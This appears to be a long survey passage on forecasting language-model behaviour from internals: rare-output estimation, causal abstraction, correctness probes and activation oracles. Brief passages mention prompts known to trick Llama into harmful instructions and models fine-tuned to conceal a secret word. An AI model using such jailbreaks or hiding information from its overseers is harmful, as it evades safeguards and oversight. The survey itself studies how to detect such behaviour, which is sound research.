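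*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares methods that extrapolate from activations with methods that search for inputs likely to trigger the rare output and then correct for the search. The best activation method was more accurate than always giving the same estimate, but less accurate than the best search method. The tests used eight kinds of text, including Spanish and hexadecimal numbers. On an error measure where lower is better, the best search method averaged 2.2 in one set of tests and 3.2 in another, compared with 3.8 and 4.9 for the best activation method and 6.5 and 6.9 for the constant estimate.

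Later work explains why both approaches can fail. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that the search often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs, so its estimate is zero. Activation methods may first transform the activations so that they are uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, if a is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then a and a² are uncorrelated, although a determines a². In practice, the remaining dependence mainly caused overestimates for rare events, as in the two-unit example.

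The paper proposes breaking a rare event into a series of more common steps. If there are six levels and the probability of reaching each one from the level before is one in ten, the final event has a probability of one in a million, but none of the six steps is hard to observe. The steps don't need to be independent, because each probability is conditional on reaching the previous level. The six probabilities are estimates, so the result is still a weak prediction.

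In its 2026 paper, the Alignment Research Center used calculation to estimate the average output of wide multi-layer perceptrons with random weights. The method ran no sample inputs and was much more efficient than sampling. But these networks were untrained, and training gives the weights structure that makes it risky to assume independence. Neyman and colleagues conjectured more broadly in 2025 that a calculation based on a network's mechanism can match or beat any other estimation procedure. The success with random networks is encouraging but doesn't settle that conjecture.

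*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) objects that existing estimates of rare behaviour have no guarantee of accuracy, and proposes probabilistic bounds that have one. This would be an improvement for someone deciding whether to release a model. However, a bound that depends on random samples and holds with 99 per cent confidence could still be wrong because of an unlucky sample. The forecaster can make a strong prediction that the procedure will give a valid bound at least 99 per cent of the time, but only a weak one that any particular bound is valid.

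### Do the proofs cover anything that matters?

Verification proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. As with an inexact copy, this is manageable when the margin exceeds a proven limit on the rounding error. Gross and colleagues handle rounding in a separate part of their proofs, and PyRAT, which came third in the competition, is designed to allow for it on ordinary processors. Claims with almost no margin remain doubtful. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample very close to the boundary may be valid on one system but not on another.

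The more serious complaint is that a formal property may have little to do with harm. In one of the competition's benchmarks, the claims concern an indoor camera that moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. In another, small networks have to recognise medical questions, or questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier checks a box in that 30-dimensional space that contains several rewordings of the sentence. The winner proved 418 of these claims and refuted 662. A proof covers only rewordings that fall inside the box, and nobody has verified the language model that turns them into numbers. Some refutations may involve points that no sentence would produce.

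Advocates reply that the specification can include more of the world. For one set of control tasks in the competition, the designers combined the network with equations for the system it controls, so the verifier could check whether the combined system stays safe from every starting state in a given range. Dalrymple and colleagues want to do this for powerful AI systems in general. Their 2024 paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Gross and colleagues cite as a case for formal proofs, proposes proving that a system meets a safety specification relative to an explicit mathematical model of its surroundings.

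This is a good reply for a machine whose surroundings obey known equations. The prediction is then strong for the combined system, and engineers can test the equations separately. The reply is less convincing for a chatbot, because a proof would need a mathematical model of how people react to what they read and a precise definition of harm. Defining harm as whatever a second neural network flags would make the claim precise, but the proof would then show only that the second network never flags anything, and that network can make mistakes.

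## Forecasts from mechanisms tested by intervention

Nobody can yet prove what a large chatbot will write, but researchers can test ideas about how it works by changing its activations and watching the output, then use the ideas that pass to make forecasts. For example, if a model usually answers a kind of question by comparing two numbers, a forecaster can check whether it made the comparison this time.

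Such tests usually use the framework of causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) present in *Causal Abstraction* as a theoretical foundation for reverse-engineering networks. A researcher proposes a simple causal model of a task, with a few named variables and rules connecting them, and proposes which activations hold each variable. She then tests the match by intervention, changing an activation during a forward pass.

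### Swapping values between inputs

For positive inputs, the two-unit network answers "yes" exactly when x₂ lies between half of x₁ and twice x₁. This suggests a simple causal model with two variables:

- LOW is true if x₂ is more than half of x₁.
- HIGH is true if x₂ is less than twice x₁.
- The answer is "yes" if both are true.

The activation h₁ = max(0, 2·x₁ − x₂) is above 0 exactly when HIGH is true, so h₁ may represent HIGH. To test this, we run the network on one input, the base, but replace h₁ with its value from another input, the source. We make the same swap in the simple model, taking LOW from the base and HIGH from the source. If h₁ represents HIGH, the network and the simple model should give the same answer.

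| Base | Source | h₁ from source | Network's output | Simple model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.8) | (1, 0.9) | 1.1 | 0.5, yes | yes |
| (1, 0.8) | (1, 3) | 0 | −0.6, no | no |
| (2, 0.5) | (1, 0.8) | 1.2 | −3.3, no | no |
| (2, 0.5) | (10, 1) | 19 | 14.5, yes | no |

Each row shows an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these swaps in which the network's answer matches the simple model's, here 75 per cent. The last swap fails because the network uses the size of h₁, not just whether it is above 0. Testing only the first three swaps would have given an IIA of 100 per cent.

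In trained networks, a variable is often spread over many activations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network trained to take two pairs of objects and judge whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Researchers could not find the expected variables in any group of units, but they found them after rotating the axes used to describe the space of activations.

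Suppose a variable is stored in the sum of two activations, which are (0, 2) for the base and (3, 1) for the source. To swap only the variable, we take the source's sum, 4, and keep the base's difference, −2, which gives (1, 3). In general,

new = (I − QᵀQ)·base + QᵀQ·source

where Q lists the chosen directions, QᵀQ keeps the part of the activations that lies along them, and I − QᵀQ keeps the rest. A method called distributed alignment search finds Q by training. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains, the network and the simple model stay fixed, and training adjusts only the mapping until the swaps give the answers the simple model requires.

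### Predicting whether an answer is correct

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, asked whether mechanisms found this way can predict a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with about 8 billion weights, and used simple causal models that earlier researchers had proposed and checked. There were five tasks:

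- IOI: read a sentence about two people, one of whom is named twice, and give the other's name.
- PriceTag: decide whether a price falls within a range.
- RAVEL: name the country a city is in.
- MMLU: answer multiple-choice exam questions.
- UnlearnHP: follow an instruction to refuse questions about Harry Potter.

For each task, Huang and colleagues made two shifted settings by changing something that should not matter, such as the currency symbol or the wording. The changes lowered the model's accuracy by 1 to 27 percentage points. Each test set had equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, so always forecasting "correct" would be right half the time.

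Their first method is counterfactual simulation. On the price-range task, it works like this:

1. Using familiar prompts that the model answers correctly, the researchers locate two checks: that the price is above the lower limit and that it is below the upper one. Both turn up at the token for the whole-number part of the price, the first in layers 8 to 10 and the second in layers 11 and 12.
2. The model receives a new prompt, such as whether an item at £7 costs between £5 and £10, and answers "yes". In the simple model, "yes" requires both checks to be true.
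3. The researchers copy the activations for the lower check into a run on a familiar prompt, such as whether $6 is between $8 and $12. The lower check was false there and the upper check was true, so the simple model's answer changes from "no" to "yes".
4. They record whether the network's answer also changes to "yes". They repeat this with other familiar prompts, and test the upper check in the same way.
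5. The score is the share of runs in which the network and the simple model agree. A high score is a forecast that the original answer was correct.

The reasoning is that if the copied check works normally in many other prompts, the model probably solved the new prompt in its usual way. A variant of the method uses the probabilities of the first few tokens instead of the whole answer.

The second method, value probing, reads the located activations without copying anything between runs. The researchers train a simple classifier on familiar prompts to tell from these activations whether a check is true or false. For a new prompt, the score is the probability of the likelier value. If the classifier gives "true" a probability of 0.97, the forecast is that the model will answer correctly. If it gives 0.55, the forecast is less favourable. A probability of 0.97 for "false" gives the same score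 as 0.97 for "true", because the forecast depends on whether the check has a clear value.

### How well the forecasts worked

Huang and colleagues measured success by AUC-ROC, the chance that a method's score ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They compared their methods with confidence scores, which use the probabilities the model gave to its own output. They also compared them with probes trained to recognise correct answers from activations, whether or not those activations affect the output. For methods with several versions, the table shows the best result.

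| Task and setting | Confidence score | Probe on last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, familiar | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.907 | 0.888 |
| PriceTag, new currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 | 0.777 |
| IOI, familiar | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 | 0.804 |
| IOI, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 | 0.611 |
| MMLU, familiar | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.785 | 0.798 |
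| MMLU, distracting option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 | 0.774 |
| UnlearnHP, familiar | 0.682 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.774 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 | 0.649 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in 8 of the 10 shifted settings and improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. Its advantage was smaller on familiar prompts. On PriceTag with the original currency symbol, the last-token probe scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation 0.907. When the symbol changed, the probe's score fell to 0.627, while counterfactual simulation's fell only to 0.856.

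On familiar MMLU questions, neither new method beat the confidence score. The questions cover 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to international law. The simple causal model describes only the step common to all of them, how the language model picks an option from a list, and not how it works out which option is right.

Mappings with a higher IIA generally gave better forecasts, but the relationship disappeared as IIA approached 1. Some activations in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted correctness poorly on shifted inputs. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these values easily whether or not it answers correctly. A variable can therefore pass the intervention test but be of little use for forecasting.

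The balanced test sets also make warnings look more dependable than they would be in ordinary use. Suppose a threshold catches 80 per cent of wrong answers but also flags 20 per cent of correct ones. In a balanced set, 80 per cent of the flagged answers are wrong. On PriceTag with a new currency symbol, the model is right 91 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, the threshold would flag 72 of the 90 wrong ones and 182 of the 910 correct ones, so only 28 per cent of the flagged answers would be wrong.

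### What exactly was forecast

Counterfactual simulation estimates whether an answer the model has already given is right, which is useful when nobody has checked the answer. It produces a score after the model has answered the prompt and researchers have run the model again on a series of other prompts, so it doesn't predict what the model will write.

A forecaster can use value probing earlier, before the model generates anything, because the two price checks are in the prompt's activations. She still learns only how likely the answer is to be correct. If she knows that the right answer is "yes", this amounts to a forecast of "yes". For a question with many acceptable answers, though, it tells her little about which words the model will use.

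Correctness also depends on facts outside the network. Running an exact copy of Llama would show which country it names for a city, but not whether the city is actually there. To make a strong prediction that the answer will be correct, the forecaster must include the right answer, or something that implies it, in her specification.

### Why the forecasts are weak

Intervention provides better evidence than correlation that an activation matters, but Huang and colleagues' forecasts could still fail even if all their evidence is true, partly because that evidence comes from a sample. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines causal abstraction relative to a particular set of input pairs, so even a perfect match on that set does not by itself show that other pairs will match. Huang and colleagues trained their mappings on 10,000 pairs, but the PriceTag template uses numbers from 0 to 20 with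 up to two decimal places, which allows about 4 billion prompts in its familiar wording alone, and about 10¹⁹ pairs.

The rest of the network also affects the answer. Counterfactual simulation deals with this by averaging over other prompts:

P(Y | V) = average over B of P(Y | V, B)

Here V is the located variable, Y is the answer, and B is everything else in the activations where V was found. An average over many values of B doesn't determine what happens at the value B takes in a particular run. In the two-unit network, the same value of h₁ can occur with either answer, depending on h₂. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) observes that research on large models can be seen as aiming only for approximate causal abstraction, which relaxes the requirement that the simple model and the network match.

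The model may not use the same mechanism on the next input. Huang and colleagues saw signs of a shortcut even on the price-range task: if the lower check is false, the model may answer "no" without making the upper check. A model can also reach a correct answer through a different mechanism, or use its usual mechanism and be wrong. If it misreads £12 as £9, the upper check will be true when it should be false, and will still act as "true" when copied into any other prompt. This mistake gets a high score if the researchers use the model's own answer to work out what the check should be.

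### Can any algorithm be found in any network?

A more basic objection is that a mapping can create the match it is supposed to discover. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves that task. The theorem assumes that there are only countably many inputs, that each layer keeps all the information about the input, that each layer has activations that can produce every possible output, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit in order. Roughly, the activations then identify the input, so a complicated enough mapping can recognise each case and insert activations that produce the required output.

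Sutter and colleagues also tested flexible mappings experimentally, on the task of naming the person mentioned only once. They reached an IIA of 100 per cent on untrained language models with random weights. But IIA was low when the names used for testing differed from those used to train the mapping. The theorem shows that a perfect mapping exists, but it doesn't show that a researcher can use limited data to learn one that also works on new inputs. This gives some support to Huang and colleagues, whose mappings helped to predict results in settings the mappings had not been trained on.

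The usual reply is to restrict the mapping. Geiger, Harding and Icard define a network as implementing an algorithm only relative to a permitted class of mappings, such as rotations. They write that nobody has found a causal variable in a pretrained large language model that needs a non-linear mapping, although there are examples in small networks. Huang and colleagues also used linear mappings. In the experiments on random networks, linear mappings tracked a model's progress during training much more closely than flexible ones, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify preferring linear mappings.

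*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) argues that even linear mappings can mislead. The researchers trained one to find an absurd rule in Pythia-1b, a small language model, by which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. The swaps shifted the model's choice of verb as the rule required. One direction in the activations separated masculine from feminine subjects, another affected the verb, and the mapping linked the two, although there is no reason to think the model does so in normal use. A forecaster who relied on this rule would expect "are" after "The woman next to the counter", where a competent model writes "is".

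That mistake shows up immediately in ordinary outputs, but a false account that gives the right outputs is harder to detect. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same kind of mapping found a "carry the one" variable for adding two-digit numbers, and swapping it changed the tens digit as expected. Yet removing the two directions the mapping used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Other parts of the model may have compensated, so this result isn't conclusive, but it is a good reason to doubt the claim in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) that a high IIA means the network faithfully implements the proposed mechanism.

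### Several explanations at once

Several incompatible explanations may pass even strict tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough to search thoroughly. They tested two candidate algorithms, both of which passed, and found 159 ways of locating them in the network with perfect IIA. They also found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each.

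Larger networks allowed more explanations, while training on several tasks at once left fewer. In a network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that such networks are very different from language models, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why.

How much this matters to a forecaster depends on whether the explanations imply different outputs. If two of them fit all the swaps anyone has tried but imply different answers to the next prompt, the evidence doesn't settle the forecast. She needn't choose between explanations that imply the same answer. Méloux and colleagues discuss a similar pragmatic position, which accepts several explanations as long as they are useful for prediction or control. Strong predictions can't conflict, because valid deductions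 from true specifications can't lead to contradictory outputs.

### What would make such a forecast strong?

A forecaster who wants a strong prediction has to prove, not just check on a sample, that the network gives the same answer as the simple model for every input in a stated set. She must then confirm that the next input belongs to that set. Approximate agreement can be enough. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) calls an interpretation η-faithful if its output differs from the network's by less than η. If someone proves this for every input in the set, the network must give the simple model's answer whenever that answer leads by a wide enough margin, as with Hadad and colleagues' circuits for image classifiers.

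The proof doesn't have to show that the simple model describes the network's internal steps. The rule for the two-unit network, that x₂ must lie between half and twice x₁, supports strong predictions for all positive inputs, although it failed one of the four swaps. That swap left the network with h₁ at 19 and h₂ at 1.5. The only input that produces both values is (17.5, 16), and for that input the network and the rule both give "yes". Conversely, a perfect IIA on sampled pairs may show that a researcher has understood the mechanism, but it doesn't prove what the next output must be.

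She could instead prove a limit on the influence of everything outside the located variable, as the earlier proof did for h₂ in the two-unit network. For Llama, she would have to bound the effect of all the other activations through the remaining layers, and verifiers still don't work well on transformers thousands of times smaller.

A strong forecast that an answer will be correct also requires the simple model's answer to be right. This is easy on the price-range task, where the simple model only has to compare three numbers, but for MMLU it would have to contain the answers to the exam.

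## Forecasts from internal patterns that correlate with behaviour

A pattern inside a model can be a good predictor of what the model will do without causing it. A falling barometer forecasts a storm, but holding the needle still would not prevent the storm. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) asked in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* whether patterns that appear while a network processes familiar inputs can show how it will treat unfamiliar ones. Their forecasts often succeeded, even where interventions suggested that the pattern had no effect on the behaviour or worked against it.

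### Two rules that fit the same training data

Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers, with 53,000 to 153,000 weights each, to label strings of brackets "true" or "false". The training labels fitted two different rules:

- Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- Under the nesting rule, closing brackets must also never outnumber opening ones at any point, reading from left to right.

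If o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n, the counting rule requires o(n) = c(n). The nesting rule also requires o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j.

| String | Opening | Closing | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Type used in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | 3 | 3 | true | true | yes |
| `(())))` | 2 | 4 | false | false | yes |
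| `))((()` | 3 | 3 | true | false | no |

For `))((()`, the running count of opening brackets minus closing ones is −1, −2, −1, 0, 1, 0. The counting rule gives "true" because the count ends at 0, but the nesting rule gives "false" because the count drops below 0 along the way. The training data contained no strings on which the two rules disagree, so a model could learn either rule and still label every training string correctly.

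Every model labelled at least 99 per cent of familiar strings correctly, but the models disagreed about 1,000 new strings on which the counting rule and the nesting rule conflict. Sixty-six models labelled all the new strings "true", as the counting rule requires. Only three labelled them all "false", as the nesting rule requires, so most of the models that seem to follow the nesting rule only approximate it. Another 18 labelled a new string "true" if it began with an opening bracket. They can't have been using this rule on familiar strings, because it would have mislabelled half of the "false" ones.

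### Reading the rule from attention

A transformer's attention consists of separate units called heads. Each head divides its attention among all earlier positions, and each position's share determines how much information the head takes from it. These models give their answer at a marker at the end of the string, so Li and colleagues examined where each head was attending from that marker.

In `(())))`, closing brackets outnumber opening ones at the last two positions, so these positions violate the nesting rule. A head tracks violations in a string if a single threshold separates the shares it gives to violating positions from the shares it gives to the others. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it does this in at least 80 per cent of the familiar strings that contain both kinds of position. They found two main types:

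- A violation-detecting head consistently gives more attention to violating positions.
- A sign-matching head favours violating positions if the last position is a violation, and the other positions if it isn't.

The forecast was that a model with at least one hierarchical head would follow the nesting rule on new strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head labelled most new strings as the nesting rule requires. Of all the models that did so, 68 per cent had such a head. The forecast is weak, and it has actual counterexamples, because the other 4 per cent of models with such a head didn't follow the rule.

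A forecaster could also guess the rule from how a model was built and trained. Li and colleagues therefore compared forecasts from the heads with forecasts based only on the number of layers, the number of heads per layer and the weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small. They fitted each method on some models and tested it on others. In one test, they split the models at random. In another, every test model had a combination of depth and weight decay missing from the fitting group. The table shows the average AUC-ROC.

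| Basis of the forecast | Random test models | Unseen training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, heads per layer and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The internals were less informative than the settings when the settings were familiar, but they became valuable when the settings were new, because the forecast based on settings then did little better than guessing. The general statistics worked slightly better than the interpretable heads, even though they did not use the idea of a violation.

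### Removing the pattern

To test whether the heads caused the behaviour, Li and colleagues forced every head in a model to spread its attention equally over all earlier positions. In models with violation-detecting heads, this made the labels for new strings fit the nesting rule less well, as expected if those heads help to apply it. In models with sign-matching heads, the labels fitted the rule better, so these heads hindered rule-following even though their presence predicted it.

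These opposite effects appeared only when the researchers classified heads by their attention on the new strings, which a forecaster would not yet have seen. When they classified heads by their attention on familiar strings, removing either type's patterns tended to make the models follow the nesting rule less closely. Of the sign-matching heads found on familiar strings, 25 per cent favoured violations on new ones. So the most surprising result doesn't apply directly to the heads that the forecast used, although it shows that a pattern can correlate with a behaviour and still counteract it.

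On familiar strings, the intervention lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.6 per cent. Its effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated, at 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Li and colleagues suggest that models have backup mechanisms that can compensate for the loss of a head on familiar inputs but become unreliable on new ones. If so, a component whose removal changes nothing on familiar inputs may still matter on new ones.

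The second experiment used 79 language models with about 19 million weights each, trained to turn statements into yes-or-no questions. Moving the first auxiliary verb and moving the main clause's auxiliary verb both turn "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" The two rules produce different questions from "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

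Li and colleagues searched 79 models for an attention head that gave the main auxiliary more than a fifth of its attention just before the question began, in at least 80 per cent of familiar sentences. They found one in 59 models. About 76 per cent of these models mostly moved the main auxiliary in new sentences, and 85 per cent of all the models that did so had the head. These figures imply that about 67 per cent of the 79 models mostly moved the main auxiliary, so finding the head raised the probability of that behaviour by about nine percentage points. Removing the heads changed the models' behaviour on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average, so the heads helped predict the behaviour but had no detectable effect on it.

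### Do causes make better forecasts?

Intervention results seem to suggest the opposite. Huang, Tao and colleagues based their forecasts for Llama on activations that had passed intervention tests, and these forecasts usually did better on shifted inputs than those from probes that ignored causal role. But the forecasts in the two studies were about different things.

| | Li and colleagues | Huang, Tao and colleagues |
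|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Which general rule a model follows | Whether one answer is correct |
| Cases compared | Many models trained on the same task | Many answers, mainly from one model |
| Weights per model | Up to about 19 million | About 8 billion |

These findings are compatible. A model with a sign-matching head has that head whether its next answer is right or wrong, so the head's presence can't be used to predict which it will be. That prediction requires something that varies from one answer to the next, and the activations that produce the answer are a sensible place to look. A pattern can be used to forecast which rule a model has learned even if it is only a by-product of the training that led to the rule. Li and colleagues compare this with genetics, where researchers have linked red hair to painkiller tolerance without supposing that one causes the other.

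In Li and colleagues' bracket models, the heads that opposed the nesting rule were about as good a sign of it as the heads that helped to apply it. This conflicts with the claim that only causes can forecast well, though Huang, Tao and colleagues didn't make that claim. Nobody has shown that the finding holds in larger models. Testing this would be expensive, because a developer with one large model would have to train hundreds more to see which patterns go with which rules.

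### Probes that forecast success

With a single large model, a forecaster can instead compare the model's own answers. She records the model's activations as it reads thousands of questions, notes which questions it answers correctly, and trains a probe on the activations to distinguish those questions from the ones it gets wrong. The probe then forecasts whether the model will answer a new question correctly, before the model has written anything.

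Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used a very simple probe on six models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They averaged the activations at the last token of the question for correct and incorrect answers, giving μ₁ and μ₀. The score for a new activation h is

score = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

where w = μ₁ − μ₀, μ is the midpoint between the averages, and ‖w‖ is the length of w. Suppose there are only two activations, with averages of (4, 1) for correct answers and (2, 1) for incorrect ones. Then w = (2, 0) and μ = (3, 1). A question with activations (3.5, 7) gets a score of 0.5, slightly on the "correct" side. The second activation has no influence, because its average is the same in both groups.

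The researchers trained the probe on trivia questions and tested it on other subjects. It ranked answers by likely correctness better than the models' own stated confidence or a classifier that saw only the text of the question. It beat the better of the two by 5 to 18 percentage points of AUC-ROC on naming a city's country and by 10 to 22 on people's birth years. But on new trivia questions, a text classifier did slightly better than the probe. The text apparently contained clues that worked only for trivia, while the probe seems to have picked up something more general about whether the model knew the answer.

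The trivia probe performed close to chance on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, no matter how many questions it was trained on. But it beat the other methods by 28 to 39 points on sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", so its difficulty seems to lie in problems that take several steps, rather than in arithmetic itself. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest instead that models represent factual and arithmetical correctness differently.

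In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to forecast success on mathematical problems. For one small model, it reached an AUC-ROC of 0.84, against 0.64 for a forecast from the words in the problem. They also varied how long GPT-OSS-20B reasoned before answering, and tested whether the probe could predict if the most common of five answers was right.

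| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | Linear probe | Words in the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 |

As the model reasoned for longer, its answers improved but the forecasts got worse. One likely reason is that more of what determines the answer then happens after the point where the probe is applied. At high effort, a non-linear probe still reached 0.76, so the activations held useful information that the linear probe missed. But the non-linear probe did far worse than the linear one at ranking competition problems by how often the model would solve them.

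The probes were also better at predicting how hard people find a problem than how often the model solves it. This could mislead a forecaster, because a model may easily solve a problem that most students cannot. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test whether a probe trained on mathematics works for programming, so it is unclear how far their results apply to new kinds of problem.

Even an imperfect probe can save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues used one probe per model to forecast each model's chance of solving a problem, then chose a model for that problem by weighing this chance against the model's cost. On one mathematical test, this matched the best single model's accuracy of 92 per cent at about 70 per cent lower cost. Occasional errors are tolerable here because a bad forecast only wastes computation or adds one more wrong answer.

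### Forecasting errors, and refusals

If a model samples its answers at random, whether the next answer will be wrong depends partly on the draw. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) therefore defines the quantity to forecast as the total probability of all the wrong answers:

p* = Σₐ p(a|x) · 1[a is incorrect]

Here p(a|x) is the probability of answer a to prompt x, and the bracketed term is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and two wrong answers 0.3 and 0.1, p* is 0.4. The weights, the prompt, the sampling settings and which answers are right determine p*. A probe only estimates it from the activations it reads, so an estimate of 0.4 would be a weak prediction even if it happened to be exact.

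A forecaster can also wait until the model has started reasoning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a test on a model that passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly. After 48 tokens of reasoning, a probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUC-ROC of 0.758. The test covered 412 cases in which the model had not yet stated an answer, and only 45 of these ended in a wrong answer. A language model fine-tuned to make the same forecast from the visible text did better. Access to internals gives no advantage if the text contains the same clues and a better predictor can use them.

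The evidence for forecasting refusals is less direct. Researchers have found directions in activations that are linked to refusing a request. To test whether these directions can forecast refusals, they would have to measure activations along them before the model replies, for a mix of requests that it will refuse and accept, and check how often the forecast is right. *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) proposes a broader target than whether an answer is right or wrong. It would predict a summary of the activations that a model will have while answering, including how that summary varies across sampled answers.

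### Models trained to read activations

Each probe forecasts only what someone trained it to forecast. Several groups have instead trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language.

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-part reader for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An encoder compares the activations at each token with 32,768 learned concepts and keeps the 16 strongest matches. A decoder, which is a modified copy of Llama, receives these concepts and a question, and generates an answer. The encoder does not receive the question, so it must select concepts that are useful for many questions. People can inspect the concepts used to produce an answer.

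The researchers first gave Llama passages from the web and trained the decoder to predict the next 16 tokens from Llama's activations. They then trained it on questions about what Llama assumed about its users. They argue that a decoder that succeeds at predicting a model has learned something true about the model's internal structure. This doesn't follow for the first stage, because the correct answer was the rest of the web passage, not what Llama would have written. The decoder could improve by learning what kind of text Llama was reading.

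One test used prompts that were already known to trick Llama into giving harmful instructions. The researchers asked the decoder what Llama was thinking about before it replied. For one type of prompt, the decoder mentioned the harmful subject about half the time, while other methods did so less than 30 per cent of the time. This is evidence that the activations contained a warning, but it doesn't fully test the decoder's ability to forecast. Every test prompt had succeeded, so the result doesn't show how often the decoder would raise a false alarm about a harmless prompt.

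The work on refusals has a similar limit. Llama consistently refused 50 openly harmful requests, usually citing users' safety, but the decoder's explanations mentioned legal liability about half the time. A concept related to legal matters was among the most active in 48 of the 50 cases, which Huang, Choi and colleagues take as support for the decoder's account. However, the automatic description of that concept also mentions full stops, so the concept may be active for many other reasons. The refusals were also already predictable from the requests, without the decoder.

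Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained their readers on about a million examples. The examples included questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words before or after the point where the researchers had recorded the activations. They then tested the readers on models with secrets, including a set of 20 that had learned to help a user guess a word without ever saying it. From prompts that didn't contain the word, the reader named it 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used internals.

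If an oracle finds that a model's secret word is "tree", we can forecast that the model will hint at the word and avoid saying it in many future conversations. The oracle had not been trained on activations from a model fine-tuned in this way, so something it had learned carried over. But it was wrong about the word in almost four cases out of five. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess incorrectly and haven't been trained to express uncertainty, so a confident answer is no more trustworthy than a hesitant one. They also acknowledge that the oracles don't reveal the mechanism behind a behaviour.

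*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that oracles can also be vague or make things up, and that some may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that. Such an oracle could seem impressive while telling a forecaster nothing she couldn't learn by reading the prompt. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. It distinguishes between whether activations contain a concept and whether an oracle can put it into words. An oracle's failure to mention a danger is therefore poor evidence that the danger is absent.

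### A competition to forecast robustness

In the AIMO Interpretability Challenge, which opened in summer 2026, entrants forecast behaviour that is broader than a single answer but narrower than a model's general rule. As Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues explain in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), entrants receive a mathematical olympiad problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change to the problem. They must forecast whether the model will also solve the changed versions. The correct label is "not robust" if the model fails on most of them.

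The changes include rewording the problem, renaming its variables, adding typing errors or irrelevant details, and removing a premise so that the problem has no solution. Some seemingly trivial changes have large effects. On one problem, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 100 to 60 per cent when the organisers reworded it. They also wrote programs that solve the problems step by step, so they can change the numbers in a problem and calculate the new answer automatically.

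The organisers planned about 1,200 training cases and 240 secret test cases, which combine 30 unpublished problems with at least eight models. They leave out borderline cases, where the model solves the original problem unreliably or the changes have no consistent effect. This makes the labels clearer, but it also makes the task easier than forecasting robustness for every problem a user might choose.

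In the organisers' early trials on one model, a probe on the last token of the problem was about 58 per cent accurate, and a classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasoned was about 69 per cent accurate. Guessing would have been right half the time. Both accuracy figures are uncertain by several percentage points. Entrants may use token probabilities and other outputs as well as weights and activations, so an entry could win without showing that studying mechanisms helps. Štefánik and colleagues scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026.

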